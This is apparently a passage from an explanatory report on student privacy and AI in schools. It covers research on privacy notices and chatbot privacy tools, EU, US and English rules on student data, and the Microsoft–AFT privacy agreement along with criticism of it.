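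Universities also have to update their notices when they use student data in new ways. In *Exploring Student Expectations in Learning Analytics*, Neugebauer, Asatryan and colleagues (2024) used a questionnaire to ask 553 students separately what they wanted from their university and what they expected it to do. The questionnaire treats permission to collect data, to pass them to an outside company and to use them for a new purpose as separate matters, according to *Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics* (2026). A student's consent to safety scanning does not cover the use of the same messages in a cheating case.

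A notice at the start of term is easy to forget by the time a student types something private. For *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) built a panel that appears when a user tries to send a chatbot personal details such as a name, address or date of birth. The user can remove the detail, make it vaguer, replace it with a false one or send it anyway. Ten computing students used the chatbot first without the panel and then with it.

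Such a panel could stop a student from giving a company a friend's phone number. It would not flag "I still don't understand fractions" as sensitive, though a student might be far more anxious to hide that from a teacher. A school chatbot would need a different reminder, such as a line beside the message box showing whether the teacher can read the conversation.

### Why notice can inform without reassuring

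The Provena survey suggested that explaining a recorder may relieve some students and worry others, and an average can hide both effects. Suppose half the students in a class think a recorder only counts keystrokes and rate their worry at 1 out of 5, while the other half think it watches them through the webcam and rate their worry at 5. The teacher then explains that it saves a replay of their typing, and everyone's rating moves to 3. The average is 3 both before and after the explanation, even though every student now understands the tool better and half are more worried.

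Students can fully understand a monitoring system and still object to it. If a school tells them that it will keep their chats for five years and use them in disciplinary cases, the notice gives them a good reason to trust the school less. Rewording the notice won't help much, but keeping the chats for a shorter time might.

In the sensing experiment, students learned that a camera was being used to assess their attention or emotions, but they got no notice of limits on how the data would be stored and used, and no way to opt out. The sharp fall in their ratings is evidence against camera sensing, or against disclosing it without safeguards, but it doesn't show that schools should tell students less.

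### Current rules

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and universities since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The technology is therefore mostly illegal in education, although Han and colleagues describe it as high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category does include any AI system meant to monitor students and detect forbidden behaviour during tests. Duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and telling people when a system helps to make decisions about them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A university buying exam software should check which date now applies.

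The main US law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect their child's education records, and this right passes to the student at 18 or on entering college. Schools generally need consent to disclose identifiable records, but they can disclose them without consent to a company working for the school under its direct control, or in response to a court order or subpoena. A separate law, COPPA, requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13.

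Even AI companies can be confused about how FERPA applies to chatbots. Anthropic said in summer 2026 that its Claude for Teachers program would align with the law, then clarified in August that teachers who uploaded student work might still break it unless their district gave further approval, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026).

England's Department for Education publishes product safety standards for generative AI in schools. Under these standards, products should log activity and alert staff to harmful content, which involves some monitoring. Products should also provide regular privacy notices, in age-appropriate language, that explain how they use pupils' data and where they process it. The standards are guidance for schools and suppliers, unlike FERPA and the AI Act, which are law.

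### Microsoft's commitments and its critics

In September 2026 Microsoft became the first large AI developer to accept binding privacy standards written with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with nearly 1.9 million members. Microsoft signed the agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction, which trains teachers. Sparks reports that the academy came out of a $23 million partnership between the union and Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies help fund the body that enforces the standards.

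The contract, the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), says that student data belong to the school and its students. The company may not sell the data or use them to train AI models, with a narrow exception for safety and security tools. It must store the data in the European Union or North America and report a suspected breach within 72 hours. If a school asks for data to be deleted, the company must remove them from its active systems within 180 days, unless a legal exception applies. The contract also provides for services that keep no prompts or answers, in which case the customer would be responsible for any lasting record of the chats.

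The contract bars keystroke logging, behavioural tracking and gaze tracking unless the school approves them in writing, so a school can still choose to record how students write. A safety exception also lets the company scan for signs of self-harm, bullying or threats. The union, AFT, went further than the contract when it announced that the agreement ensures that "students can never be tracked".

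The contract is also limited to AI products designed mainly for education, not general office software that schools use. It places duties on Microsoft but none on the school, so a teacher who reads a class's chats to look for cheating would not be breaking it. The academy does promise to teach educators not to use AI for automated discipline or for surveillance that predicts students' behaviour.

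Microsoft said the standards would apply from 1 November to all schools it has contracts with, according to ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026). Under the contract's wording, however, a district can enforce the protections only once they are part of its agreement with the company. Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* reports that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding them by 2 December. Anthropic had also adopted the standards by then.

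Removing names from data may not protect students as well as it seems to. The contract lets Microsoft use de-identified technical data to improve its products, though not to train generative AI. Sparks gives the example of a student's essay that describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. A teacher's notes mention a reading group for dyslexic students, and another teacher asks an AI tool to help write to a child whose parents are divorcing after a trip to Maine. Together, these details could reveal the student's identity, disability and family troubles. Studies have shown that AI models can identify people from scattered details, but none has used student data. Sparks's example also involves much richer material than the contract's definition of technical data should allow.

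Some critics object to the agreement's aim as well as its wording. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a pause on AI in the city's classrooms, called it "a giant nothingburger" because it didn't deal with AI's effects on learning and well-being. Josh Golin of Fairplay, an online safety organisation, thought the protections were meaningful but would work only if all the AI companies signed up. When he spoke in September, Google, the largest supplier of technology to American schools, had not said whether it would offer similar terms. He also worried that schools would take good privacy terms as a reason to use the product.
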